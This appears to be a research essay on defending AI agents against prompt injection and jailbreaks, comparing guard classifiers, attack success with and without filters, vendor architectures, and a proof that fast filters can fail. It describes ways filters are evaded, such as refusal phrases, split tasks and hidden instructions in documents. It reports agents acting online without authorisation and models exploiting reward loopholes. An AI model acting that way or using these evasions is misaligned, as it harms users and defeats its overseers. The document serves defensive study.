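Karne calculated the shift in the fourth column from 450 harmless prompts rewritten at the same three levels, so it contains no information about harmful aims. Yet at full strength it made the guard flag nearly everything, so the guard apparently treats bluntness itself as evidence of harm. The result comes from one guard and one kind of intervention, and removing one harm direction doesn't remove everything the guard represents about harm. Karne says the result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it.

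### Retraining the guard

If a guard relies on wording, training could teach it not to. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and kept 197 for testing, with the threshold reset each time to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. The results depended heavily on which other examples went into the training data:

| Training data | Recall on answered indirect requests | Harmless indirect prompts flagged | Harmless prompts with a harm word flagged | Recall on 24 other benchmarks |
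|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests as first written | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus safe prompts that resemble harmful ones | 91% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 44% |

Training the guard on harmful requests in all three wordings nearly closed the gap, but it then flagged 16% of harmless prompts that used indirect language, because its training data had included such language only in harmful examples. Adding harmless prompts in the same three wordings mostly fixed this, though the guard then caught somewhat fewer harmful requests.

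The guard still flagged 9.4% of harmless questions that contain a violent word, such as how to kill a computer process. To reduce these false positives, Karne added 1,350 safe prompts that look harmful to the training data, taken from an existing test of excessive refusals. They made little difference to the false positives and removed the improvement on other benchmarks. Many were indirect requests on sensitive subjects, labelled safe, and persuasive jailbreaks use much the same style. When Karne added them to the training set that had only the original wordings, recall on answered requests fell to 4%.

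A better remedy was to write harmless requests containing violent words in all three wordings, and to penalise the guard during training for changing its scores on harmless prompts. This version flagged 4.8% of the harmless questions with a violent word and kept recall on answered requests at 88%, but it caught fewer persuasive jailbreaks. In general, a guard learns to treat a style as evidence for a label if the style appears only under that label.

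Karne's experiment covers misuse by users, so it doesn't measure how filters handle planted instructions. It also left out some of the most dangerous subjects, because the model that rewrote the requests refused 29 of them, mostly about biology. All seven monitors examined only the request. A filter that reads outputs, or the whole exchange as Anthropic's does, has a better chance of catching an indirect request, because the answer may spell out what the question only implied.

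### Refusal phrases in harmful answers

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that some output filters, or guards, classify a harmful answer as harmless if it contains a phrase of refusal. They tested three such phrases on nine guards by inserting them into 282 harmful answers without changing anything else. One guard, WildGuard, recognised 67.4% of the original answers as harmful. When the phrase came at the start, at least one of the three changed WildGuard's verdict to harmless on 37.7% of all the answers, which is more than half of those it had caught. Three control sentences, such as a fact about geography, changed the verdict on only 0.7%.

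The likely cause is again an imbalance in the training data. WildGuard's training set contains 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labelled harmless. Two guards trained on data with more varied safe answers, including offers of alternative help, changed their verdicts on only about 5% of the harmful answers, close to their rates with the control sentences. In families with several sizes of guard, the smaller ones were generally more vulnerable, which is a problem for developers who choose small guards to save money.

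Feng and colleagues partly repaired seven of the guards by suppressing a few internal components associated with the shortcut. This cut the average rate of changed verdicts from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the guards remained about as good at recognising real refusals. The researchers edited finished answers, so their figures don't show how often a model apologises and then helps anyway, but output filters are meant to catch such answers.

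### The same attacks with and without safeguards

For prompt injection, the most direct evidence comes from developers who run the same test twice, once with a filter and once without. The share of successful attacks that the filter removes is

1 − (success rate with the filter ÷ success rate without it)

Comparing attack success with and without a filter estimates the recall that matters, which is the filter's recall on attacks that the model falls for. VentureBeat reports an early comparison for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Anthropic's later tests of this kind used 14 scenarios, and these percentages match 11 and 8 of 14, so the safeguards may have protected only three more scenarios. In a constrained coding environment, no attack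 succeeded even without safeguards, so a filter could not have improved the result.

Anthropic published more pairs in its July report on Opus 5, and others followed in September with Fable 5.1. In the coding and screen tests, the added safeguard is the detector on tool results. The browser tests used auto mode, which adds the action classifier. All these rates are per attempt, with the models reasoning before they answered:

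| Test | Model | Without | With | Successful attacks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first version of Shade | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 70% |
| | Opus 5 (July) | 0.56% | 0.18% | 68% |
| | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 78% |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 19% |
| | Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 61% |
| | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 80% |
| | Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 77% |
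| Operating a screen | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 28% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 1.46% | 35% |
| | Fable 5 | 2.50% | 1.93% | 23% |
| Browser, with auto mode | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | over 99% |
| | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | 100% |
| | Fable 5 | 6.04% | 0.09% | 99% |
| | Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 0% | 100% |

The detector usually stopped more than 60% of the coding attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but only about a quarter to a third of those on a screen. Trained resistance also tends to be weaker against screen attacks.

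A detector that stops most attempts may still protect few targets. Against the stronger version of Shade, the detector cut successful attacks on Opus 5 by 80%, but an attacker allowed 200 attempts at each of the 40 scenarios still succeeded in all of them. The attacker needed about 5.5 attempts per success on average, up from 1.1. This slows a persistent attacker and gives the operator more chances to notice the attack, but doesn't prevent it from eventually succeeding.

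Small differences in these tests mean little because the runs with and without the detector are separate. On the first coding test, the attack success rate against Mythos 5 was 0.45% without the detector and 0.41% with it, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. The detector is unlikely to have made the model more vulnerable. With so few successes, the number of scenarios they fall in can vary by chance.

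### When another model answers

The paired results for Fable 5.1 don't isolate the model, because the fallback to older models was active in both halves of each test. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses, so the results mostly measure what the detector adds to Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1's pair, 9.26% and 2.05%, is close to the pair Opus 4.8 produced when tested on its own in July, 7.03% and 2.09%.

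Anthropic reports that no attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself in that test. In the browser test, older models took over in about 16% of attempts, and those attempts produced 21 of the 29 successful attacks. The one attack that got through auto mode against Fable 5 also came after a switch to Opus 4.8. The pairs are still the right figures for customers, who get the same fallback, but they are a poor guide to the newer model's own resistance. Anthropic has since released that model's successor, Fable 5.2.

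Measuring what a filter adds is hard when the model already resists nearly every attack. In the Trajectory Labs test, which Anthropic commissioned, attacks on Claude models succeeded only about twice in 2,160 attempts without auto mode, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about its filter. Anthropic reports that attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when that model had full access and 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic review, a reduction of 69%.

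GPT-5.6 Sol with its filter was easier to attack than the Claude models without theirs, which suggests that a model's own resistance can matter more than the filter around it. But the test did not include the safeguards in either company's browser extension, and OpenAI released a new version of its automatic review shortly before the results appeared.

### Are Anthropic's two layers independent?

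Anthropic's reports on Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 both argue that an attack has to defeat the detector and the action classifier "independently" to succeed. This describes the design correctly if it means only that an attack must get past both. But the Opus 5 report also states that the layers "fail independently", which is a claim about how often they miss the same attacks.

Testing that claim requires running the same attacks four ways: with neither layer, with each layer alone, and with both. The browser tests cover only the first and the last, so they can't show how much each layer contributes. With Opus 4.8, about 406 of 1,290 attempts succeeded without safeguards and one succeeded with auto mode, so the two layers together missed roughly one in 400 of the attacks that beat the model. That result could come from two independent layers that each missed 5%, or from an action classifier that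 missed one in 400 by itself and a detector that added nothing.

The coding results partly test a related assumption, that the detector's misses are independent of the model's. If that were true, the detector would remove about the same share of successful attacks whichever model it protected. Against the stronger version of Shade, it removed 80% for Opus 5 and 19% for Sonnet 5. With reasoning turned off, the shares were 80% and 7%, and Sonnet 5 with the detector had a higher attack success rate than Opus 5 with it (37.5% compared with 17.0%), although Sonnet 5 had been much more resistant without the detector.

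The comparison is imperfect because Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests sent to Opus 5. The attacks that work on Sonnet 5 may be better disguised, or the detector may work differently with each model. Either way, multiplying a model's failure rate by a detector's average miss rate would give the wrong answer here, as it does for the 100 requests in the first table.

The two added layers may have different weaknesses, since the action classifier never receives the tool results that the detector inspects. But both would have little to detect if an attack used text that looks like ordinary data and led the agent through steps that each look like ordinary work. In August 2026, researchers reported successful attacks on Claude Code's auto mode, and Willison (2026) notes that in a few cases auto mode stopped the agent from halting the harmful code.

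## Which defences do developers and security engineers put where, and why?

Security engineers and AI developers mostly accept the same measurements but disagree about what a low attack success rate justifies. Many security engineers expect a low rate to mean fewer incidents, but they still would not give a model any power that an attacker could badly misuse. Companies that sell agents need them to send messages and change files, so they combine trained resistance with other protections and judge whether the combination is good enough.

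### Is the model a security boundary?

A security boundary works no matter what text someone sends, as a parameterised query does for a database. In July 2024, Johann Rehberger tested GPT-4o mini and found that OpenAI's instruction hierarchy did little to stop common prompt injections. Willison (2024) quotes Rehberger's conclusion that system instructions "are still not a security boundary" and should never be the only protection for data or sensitive tools. Models have become far more resistant since then, but Rehberger's advice has hardly changed. After getting past Claude Code's auto mode in August 2026, he told developers to run unattended coding agents in a sandbox, restrict their network connections, monitor them, and keep credentials away from them. Willison agreed that only a sandbox makes an agent safe if an attacker might target it.

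David C gives similar advice based on how models work, calling a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model remains confusable. David C therefore advises designers to consider what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, and to restrict those tools with ordinary software until the potential damage is tolerable. If they can't reduce it that far, the job may be a poor use of a language model.

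The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) goes further in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. He treats it as known that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but adds that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. One of his readers objected that the paper he linked concerns jailbreaks, and that a different architecture might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The objection is fair, but developers have to protect the models they have now.

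Relying on the model is risky in practice, even if perfect resistance is possible in principle, because an attacker with many targets needs only a rare failure. Anthropic itself points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. Claude Fable 5.1 failed on 0.1% of single attempts in Gray Swan's benchmark, and at that rate an average of one assistant in the thousand would obey the email. An ordinary criminal's attacks might succeed less often than the benchmark's, but sending the emails costs almost nothing.

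Willison (2026) describes a contest in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it leak a secret. The assistant's main protection was a short list of rules in its prompt, and all of the roughly 6,000 attempts failed. Willison takes this as a sign that the laboratories' training works, but still advises against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage. If the true success rate were one in 2,000, 6,000 independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time, and a more skilled attacker might succeed more often. But the volume of email led Google to suspend the account, so an attacker who needs thousands of attempts on one target will probably be noticed.

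David C recommends logging failed tool calls because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. Ariel Fogel, whose talk Poireault reports, wants monitoring and automatic containment that run as fast as the agents do, along with credentials that expire quickly.

People can also become careless when attacks rarely succeed. Rehberger applies the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance" to AI agents. Organisations that ignore a safety rule and get away with it come to treat ignoring it as normal, as happened before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Willison had long worried that nobody would take prompt injection seriously until it caused a damaging incident.

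### What the developers rely on

OpenAI says safety training stops most of the attacks it sees and limits on the agent must contain the rest. It advises developers to give the agent the same controls a human employee would have in that job. It expects the most intelligent models to resist deception better than people do, but says using one is not always feasible or cost-effective.

A developer who picks a smaller model can't easily tell how much resistance to manipulation they give up. In Anthropic's figures, quoted by Schneier, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna, two less capable versions. OpenAI's tests of planted instructions, reported by TechRepublic, rank the three in the opposite order, with attacks succeeding 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. A limit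 on the agent's tools works the same whichever ranking is right. OpenAI also found that only about 0.05% of attacks made directly through chat succeeded against Sol, so the model's training seems to protect it less well when the attack is in a document or web page.

Anthropic relies more on learned defences. Against prompt injection it combines training, a detector on tool results and a classifier on actions. Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet", and his colleague Cat Wu told Willison that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack" (Willison, 2026). Anthropic was more careful when it announced auto mode, saying that it "does not eliminate risk" and recommending that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

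Willison thinks auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, but wanted more independent evidence that it stops injections. Rehberger's attack appeared later that month. A reader pointed out to Willison that it was not a typical prompt injection, because the agent never obeyed a planted instruction. The danger came from the files around the agent, so training a model to ignore planted instructions wouldn't have helped, but a sandbox would have limited the damage.

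Google has published a detailed plan for Gemini in Chrome, its browser. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, starts from the assumption that any model that reads web pages is vulnerable. Google trains Gemini on known attacks and marks web content as untrusted, then adds four defences around the model:

- A second Gemini model, called the User Alignment Critic, approves or vetoes each action. It sees a description of the action but no web content, so a page can't mislead it directly.
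- Origin sets list the websites that the agent may read and those on which it may also click or type. A separate check, which also sees no web content, decides which sites are relevant to the task.
- A classifier looks for injections in every page while the agent works.
- The browser asks the user before the agent visits banking or medical sites or signs in with a saved password. The agent is also supposed to ask before it buys something or sends a message.

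The first release had a simpler version of the origin sets, without a separate list of sites that the agent could only read. Parker gives no attack success rates, so we can compare Google's design with the others but not its results. Like Anthropic's action classifier, the critic doesn't see the content that may have fooled the agent, so both have to judge an action with less context than the agent had.

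All three companies use ordinary software to control which web addresses an agent may load. Chrome loads an address written by the model only if it is known to be public, and OpenAI's Safe Url works in much the same way. Anthropic's chat assistant can open only addresses that the user typed or a search returned. So the companies follow the security engineers' advice where a simple rule can prevent the harm. The two groups disagree mainly about actions that no simple rule can sort into safe and unsafe, such as running a command. Anthropic uses a classifier to determine whether a command may run, while Rehberger would run the agent where a bad command can do little damage.

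### Reasons to train the model

As in the inbox example, the model usually has more context than any filter around it. Someone like Irarrázaval, who sets up an assistant at home, also benefits from the training without installing anything, as does every company that builds on the model.

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on clearly harmful requests without its production filters. Through the API with no system prompt, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of them. With the system prompt from Anthropic's chat product, it did so for 99.53%. Training alone was therefore enough for most requests, but the failure rate without the system prompt was more than ten times as high. In many of the failures, the model refused a request about illegal drugs but then gave details meant to reduce harm, which Anthropic graded strictly.

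The system prompt helped more on some topics than others. With it, the model handled 100% of simulated conversations about child safety appropriately throughout, up from 84% without it. On election integrity, the prompt made no clear difference (90% without it and 88% with it). Anthropic encourages companies that use the interface to write their own safety instructions, and they could start from Anthropic's published prompts.

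### Reasons to build defences around it

Developers can often fix an outside defence without changing the model. Anthropic's rule about web addresses originally made an exception for links on pages the assistant had already opened. Ayush Paul, a researcher, used the exception to make Claude reveal a user's name, home city and employer through the links it chose. Anthropic fixed this by removing the exception. Retraining Claude to recognise such pages would have taken longer, and another page might still have fooled it.

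Some weaknesses can't be fixed by changing such a rule. Håkon Måløy found that hidden instructions in a document could make Microsoft's Copilot for Word copy them into new documents, where they could take effect again. Microsoft had 144 days to fix the problem before Måløy published it, but Willison reports that no fix covered the whole class of attack. The problem is probably hard to fix because Copilot is meant to carry material from one document into another, so a ban on copying would also block its intended use.

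Learned filters fall somewhere in between. After Apollo Research's tests, Anthropic strengthened auto mode's classifier, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository was public. In Apollo's retest, the new version caught more attacks overall but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Developers therefore need to test even a quick repair for new gaps. If the software runs on users' own machines, the repair also has to reach those machines, which Chrome does quickly through automatic updates.

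Anthropic expects people to keep finding jailbreaks that get past its cyber classifiers, and has drafted a scale for rating their severity. It scores each jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. The company can raise the rating if there is no quick fix. It gives the lowest rating to a jailbreak that only reveals what existing tools can find, because blocking it would achieve little.

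Defences outside the model, mainly hard limits, can also be easier to audit. Parker expects people to be able to inspect Chrome's origin sets and reason about what they prevent. A classifier is another set of weights, so an auditor can test it but can't tell from inspecting the weights what it will block.

An outside defence can be easy to hide from users and easy to reverse. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to weaken the model's help with developing advanced AI without telling users, by altering their prompts or the model's internal activity. The newsletter writer thezvi recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that protests led Anthropic to replace this approach within 48 hours with a visible switch to Opus 4.8.

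A third advantage is that customers can have different rules. An organisation can add to the list of actions that auto mode must never approve, even if an employee asks for them. Google's business version of Chrome applies a company's rules on data transfers to agents, and Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, adds that an agent can't open anything the employee using it isn't allowed to open. That limit is sensible, but it would not protect the inbox in the first section, because the employee is allowed to read every message the stranger wants. The rule from Willison's exchange with Baibhav Bista would protect it, because it lowers the agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text.

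### One model behind two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, so any difference in what their customers can do comes from the safeguards and access rules. Anyone can use Fable 5.1. Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to vetted people and organisations, for whom it relaxes some filters on biology or cybersecurity. The current versions, 5.2, follow the same arrangement, and organisations can apply through a verification programme for each field.

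The difference in capability is large. In a test on known flaws in an old version of Firefox, Mythos 5.1 wrote a complete working exploit in 245 of 250 trials. Anthropic doesn't report a score for Fable 5.1, because its classifiers intervened throughout the cybersecurity tests and redirected the work to Opus 4.8, an older model. The public therefore gets roughly Opus 4.8's hacking ability.

Training alone could not easily make this distinction. Anthropic notes that penetration testers and criminals do many of the same things, and differ in who they are and what authorisation they have. A model can't check that, but a verification programme can check identity outside the conversation, and the software then applies the filters that match the account. Anthropic can also set more specific limits for the public. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have,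 but its filters block the same search in compiled programs, which is more often an attacker's technique.

Outside testers found these filters hard to beat directly. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from it alone. But in ten sessions, the testers split a task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows and never told the model the overall aim. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided, so the added danger may be small. Still, a filter that examines one conversation can't detect a plan spread over several.

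### Who can install a defence, and who can remove it

A model's developer has the most options. It can retrain the weights, attach probes, and run classifiers that customers can't bypass by changing a setting. It can also watch for suspicious patterns across many accounts. But it doesn't know which recipients a company trusts or which files an employee meant to protect.

A laboratory can also switch off its filters for a trusted partner, who then has to supply other limits. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute ran hacking exercises in which AI agents had internet access and the developers' cyber classifiers were switched off. In 122 attempts, it found 19 instances of agents acting on the internet without authorisation, sometimes against real people. Nobody had manipulated the agents, and the institute knows of no resulting harm. A restricted network would have kept the exercise contained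 even without the classifiers.

A company that builds on a rented model can write the system prompt, choose the tools, add its own filters, and enforce allowlists and sandboxes. It knows its own business well enough to set useful limits. It usually can't retrain the model as the laboratory can, attach a probe to it, or remove the laboratory's classifiers without permission.

Users can decide what to connect to an agent, state the limits of a task, and refuse an action. They can also remove protections they find inconvenient. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules letting some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts turned off. Claude Code's auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules while it runs. Administrators can set the default mode for a whole organisation or disable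 auto mode.

Someone who downloads a model's weights and runs the model themselves can add or remove any of these defences, including an activation probe. Trained refusals come with the weights, but further training can weaken them. This freedom is mostly harmless for prompt injection, since the person running the model is the likely victim and wants the protection, but someone seeking help with a weapon wants the defences gone. The arrangement that separates Fable from Mythos works only while Anthropic keeps the weights on computers it controls or trusts. A developer that publishes its weights has to decide beforehand whether to give everyone access to all of the model's capabilities.

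### Matching the defence to the harm

To stop a harm, a defence needs enough information to recognise it and the authority to prevent it. These are often in different parts of the system. For example, a list of approved recipients can block an email but contains no information about the user's purpose, while the model may understand that purpose and still have been fooled.

Attacks that make a model give a false summary or assessment are the hardest for defences outside the model to stop. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve it. The model makes no suspicious tool call, because the attack only changes the score the recruiter asked for. Software can remove hidden text, but it can't tell whether a visible qualification is real. The model can compare the claim with any other evidence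 it has, but the recruiter has to check whatever that evidence doesn't settle.

| Harm | What has the information | What has the authority to stop it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge | The model and a filter that reads the question with the answer; identity checks, for who is asking | The laboratory's filter, which can cut off the answer or pass the request to a weaker model | A task split into harmless-looking requests |
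| Hijacked action | The model and an action filter that knows what the user asked for | Permission limits and sandboxes first, then the action filter | Misuse of an action that the task needs |
| Leaked data | Software that tracks where data came from and where it is going | Hard limits on recipients and web addresses | Leaks through approved destinations |
| Deceived summary | The model, if it has other evidence; otherwise a person who can check the facts | The model before it writes, and the reader before acting on the result | A plausible lie that nobody checks |

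## How does the balance change as models grow more capable?

A more capable model usually understands an email and the request behind it better, so it should be harder to deceive. That is a reason to rely more on the model's own judgment. But it can also do more damage when someone does deceive it, which is a reason to rely more on limits around it.

### Does robustness follow capability?

OpenAI expects the most intelligent models to resist deception better than people do, and there is some evidence for this. A prompt injection could once be as simple as a direct order added to a Wikipedia article, and OpenAI says that models became less vulnerable to such orders as they became smarter. But it also says that early models often obeyed because they had seen nothing like this in training, so better training could also explain the improvement.

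Comparing models from several developers helps to separate the two explanations. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a Gray Swan competition in which participants attacked 13 models. Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other models fell in between. The correlation between a model's attack success rate and its score on GPQA Diamond, the science exam, was −0.31. Attacks tended to succeed slightly less often against more capable models, but a correlation of this size among 13 models could easily be due to chance.

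*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar correlation of −0.28 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The study gave 19 models long command-line tasks and planted attacks in files, settings and program output. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work with the leading developers, Xander Davies reports an R² of 0.097 between capability and resistance to jailbreaks. R² is the square of the correlation and measures the share of the variation between models that is statistically accounted for by capability. That share is about 10% in Davies's data and in the competition, and about 8% in *INFUSE*.

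These samples are too small to prove that capability is nearly irrelevant. With 13 models, a measured correlation of −0.31 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.74 to +0.29. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) also found no statistically significant relationship between size and robustness, but it covered only seven models, too few to detect even a fairly strong relationship.

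Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more for resisting manipulation than its raw capability, although capability may help within a family. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The rate against Gemini was 17 times the rate against Opus 4.5. Among Anthropic's models, the rates differed less than threefold, from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, the smallest.

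Davies draws the same conclusion about jailbreaks. More capable models tend to resist them a bit better, but he attributes the large gains, such as a roughly 40-fold improvement, to companies' deliberate investment in classifiers and extra training. According to the British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, protection still varies between companies, and the institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

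Training aimed at injections doesn't guarantee a good result, though. Meta's version of SecAlign was also in the competition, and the Claude and GPT models did notably better. Those models may have had more varied training, or a more capable base model may have learned more from its training. We can't tell which from the competition results.

### The same developer, and the same weights

Comparing models from the same developer removes some of the differences in training. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that on Gray Swan's benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against its successor, Opus 5. But a new generation is usually more capable and also has newer safety training, so either could explain the drop.

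Within a single generation, the more capable and expensive model doesn't always resist attacks better. In Anthropic's tests without injection filters, browser attacks succeeded 2.09% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.28% against the cheaper Sonnet 5. On tasks that involved operating a screen, the order was reversed, with 0.18% for Opus 5 and 2.25% for Sonnet 5. The fallback to Opus 4.8 was active in these tests, so some of the failures counted against Opus 5 may have come from the older model. Red-teamers had also developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7, and such attacks might work better on models more closely related to it.

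Turning a model's reasoning on and off comes closest to a controlled experiment, because the weights stay the same and only the computation before each answer changes. In the screen test, Opus 5 followed 3.57% of attacks without reasoning and 0.18% with it. Sonnet 5 improved less, from 4.86% to 2.25%. This suggests that longer reasoning helps a model detect planted instructions. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the test had only 14 scenarios and all of Opus 5's failures without reasoning came from four of them. On one coding test, Opus 5 did slightly worse with reasoning, though the fallback complicates that result too.

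Comparisons between developers' models depend on which models the attacker was trained against, as they do with fixed lists of attacks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used Gray Swan's Shade to attack a new model and cautions readers about comparing the results with those of other models, because Shade had been trained against Claude models.

### Attackers improve too

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had language models try to jailbreak one another in more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Attackers that scored higher on the social science questions in MMLU-Pro also tended to succeed more often, which fits OpenAI's observation that the best attacks now resemble social engineering, the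 manipulation con artists use on people.

If this pattern holds, a model that stays the same becomes less secure over time, because attackers get access to better models. A company that keeps an old model in service because it is cheap, or falls back on one when a classifier is triggered, would then be more exposed each year. The pairings tested jailbreaks, not prompt injections, but automated attackers have shown the same effect with prompt injections. For example, Opus 5 did far worse in Anthropic's coding test after Gray Swan had trained Shade for longer.

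The pattern also affects how to interpret improvements in published scores. If a developer tests each new model with the same attacker, the attack success rate will fall partly because the target has become more capable than the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues expect the same problem when models become more capable than human red-teamers, whose usual methods may then stop working. Developers can, however, use a new model to attack itself before anyone outside has access to it.

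Attacks that beat strong models often work on weaker ones too. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against one model in the competition and tried them on the others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the replayed attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5. Participants also found a single template that worked, with small changes, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The researchers take these results as a reason to add system-level defences, such as isolating untrusted text from the agent's decisions.

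### When the filter is weaker than the model

Developers want filters to be cheap, so a filter is often much less capable than the model it protects. This becomes a problem if the model can understand text that the filter can't. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a stronger Claude model could read disguised text that a weaker one could not, and that stronger models lost much less of their ability when requests were disguised.

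Anthropic found a similar gap when it checked the simulated computers on which it trains its models. It had used older models to look for loopholes that would let a model earn rewards by cheating, and they missed some that later models found. Anthropic has since found that weaker models catch more of these loopholes when given much more computing time. More computing time might also help a weak filter make up some of its disadvantage, but the filter would then no longer be cheap to run.

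Filters built for a different purpose also do badly. In the INFUSE tests, Nguyen and colleagues used classifiers designed to check the safety of chat messages, and attacks still succeeded about 44% of the time on a set of cases where attacks often worked. Adding defensive instructions to the prompt cut success from 58.2% to 14.3%, although it made some models worse at their ordinary tasks. Such instructions work only because of how the model was trained, so here the model's disposition contributed more than the separate filters.

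### A proof that some filters must fail

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no prompt filter can work if it must run significantly faster than the model and let ordinary prompts through. The filter may query the model while it is being developed, but it can't see the model's weights or internal activity.

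The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve, even for someone with many computers. The maker picks two large prime numbers p and q, multiplies them to get n, and chooses a starting number r. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Someone who knows only n has to square r, take the remainder, and repeat this t times in sequence. The maker knows p and q and can take a shortcut:

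e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1)

solution = r^e mod n

For example, let p = 3, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, so that n = 33. The solver squares ten times and arrives at 16. The maker divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 2 × 10 = 20, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates 2^4 = 16. With very large primes and a very large t, the maker still does little work, while the solver must do as much as the maker chose.

The argument then runs as follows:

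1. The attacker makes a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter doesn't, and encrypts a harmful request with the solution as the key.
2. To anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, the puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits.
3. A program that writes harmless prompts makes many random choices between words. The attacker runs the same program but lets these digits make the choices, so the result reads like any other harmless prompt.
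4. The model works out the digits from the choice of words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.
5. The filter can't solve the puzzle in time, so it can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one. It has to let both through or block both.

The proof assumes that nobody can do the repeated squaring much faster without knowing p and q. A large quantum computer could find p and q, but cryptographers have built other time-lock puzzles on a problem they believe quantum computers can't solve efficiently. Ball and colleagues show that even a filter with far more time than the model will fail if the model and the attacker also share a secret key. This requires the model to cooperate with the attacker.

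No real model is known to behave like the one in the proof, which must be built to look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this model is contrived, but point out that attackers have exploited weaknesses that once seemed equally artificial, such as the one used in 2016 to steal over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network. Their theorem shows that no fast prompt filter can be guaranteed to work for every model, but only testing can measure how often a particular filter will fail on ordinary attacks.

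### What the theorem leaves open

A filter on outputs may still catch the harmful answer if it is recognisably harmful. Ball and colleagues also prove that, if harm shows only when someone acts on an answer, a model could produce harmful answers that no efficient filter can tell from safe ones, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. Their definition of harm is as artificial as the model in the first proof, but the false summaries that deceive an inbox's owner pose a similar difficulty.

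The theorem also doesn't cover an activation probe, because the probe has access to the model's internals. The model has to decrypt the request before it can obey it, so the decrypted request must exist somewhere in the model's computation, and the probe doesn't have to repeat the decryption. Whether the probe recognises the decrypted request depends on its training.

A filter as strong as the model would have time to solve the puzzle. Ball and colleagues object that its developer would then have to align the filter itself, and could use it in place of the untrusted model. This objection is weaker in practice than it sounds, because a filter has a narrower job than an agent, can work from different inputs, and doesn't need permission to take actions such as sending email. Fooling two equally capable models is also harder than fooling one, unless the same text fools both.

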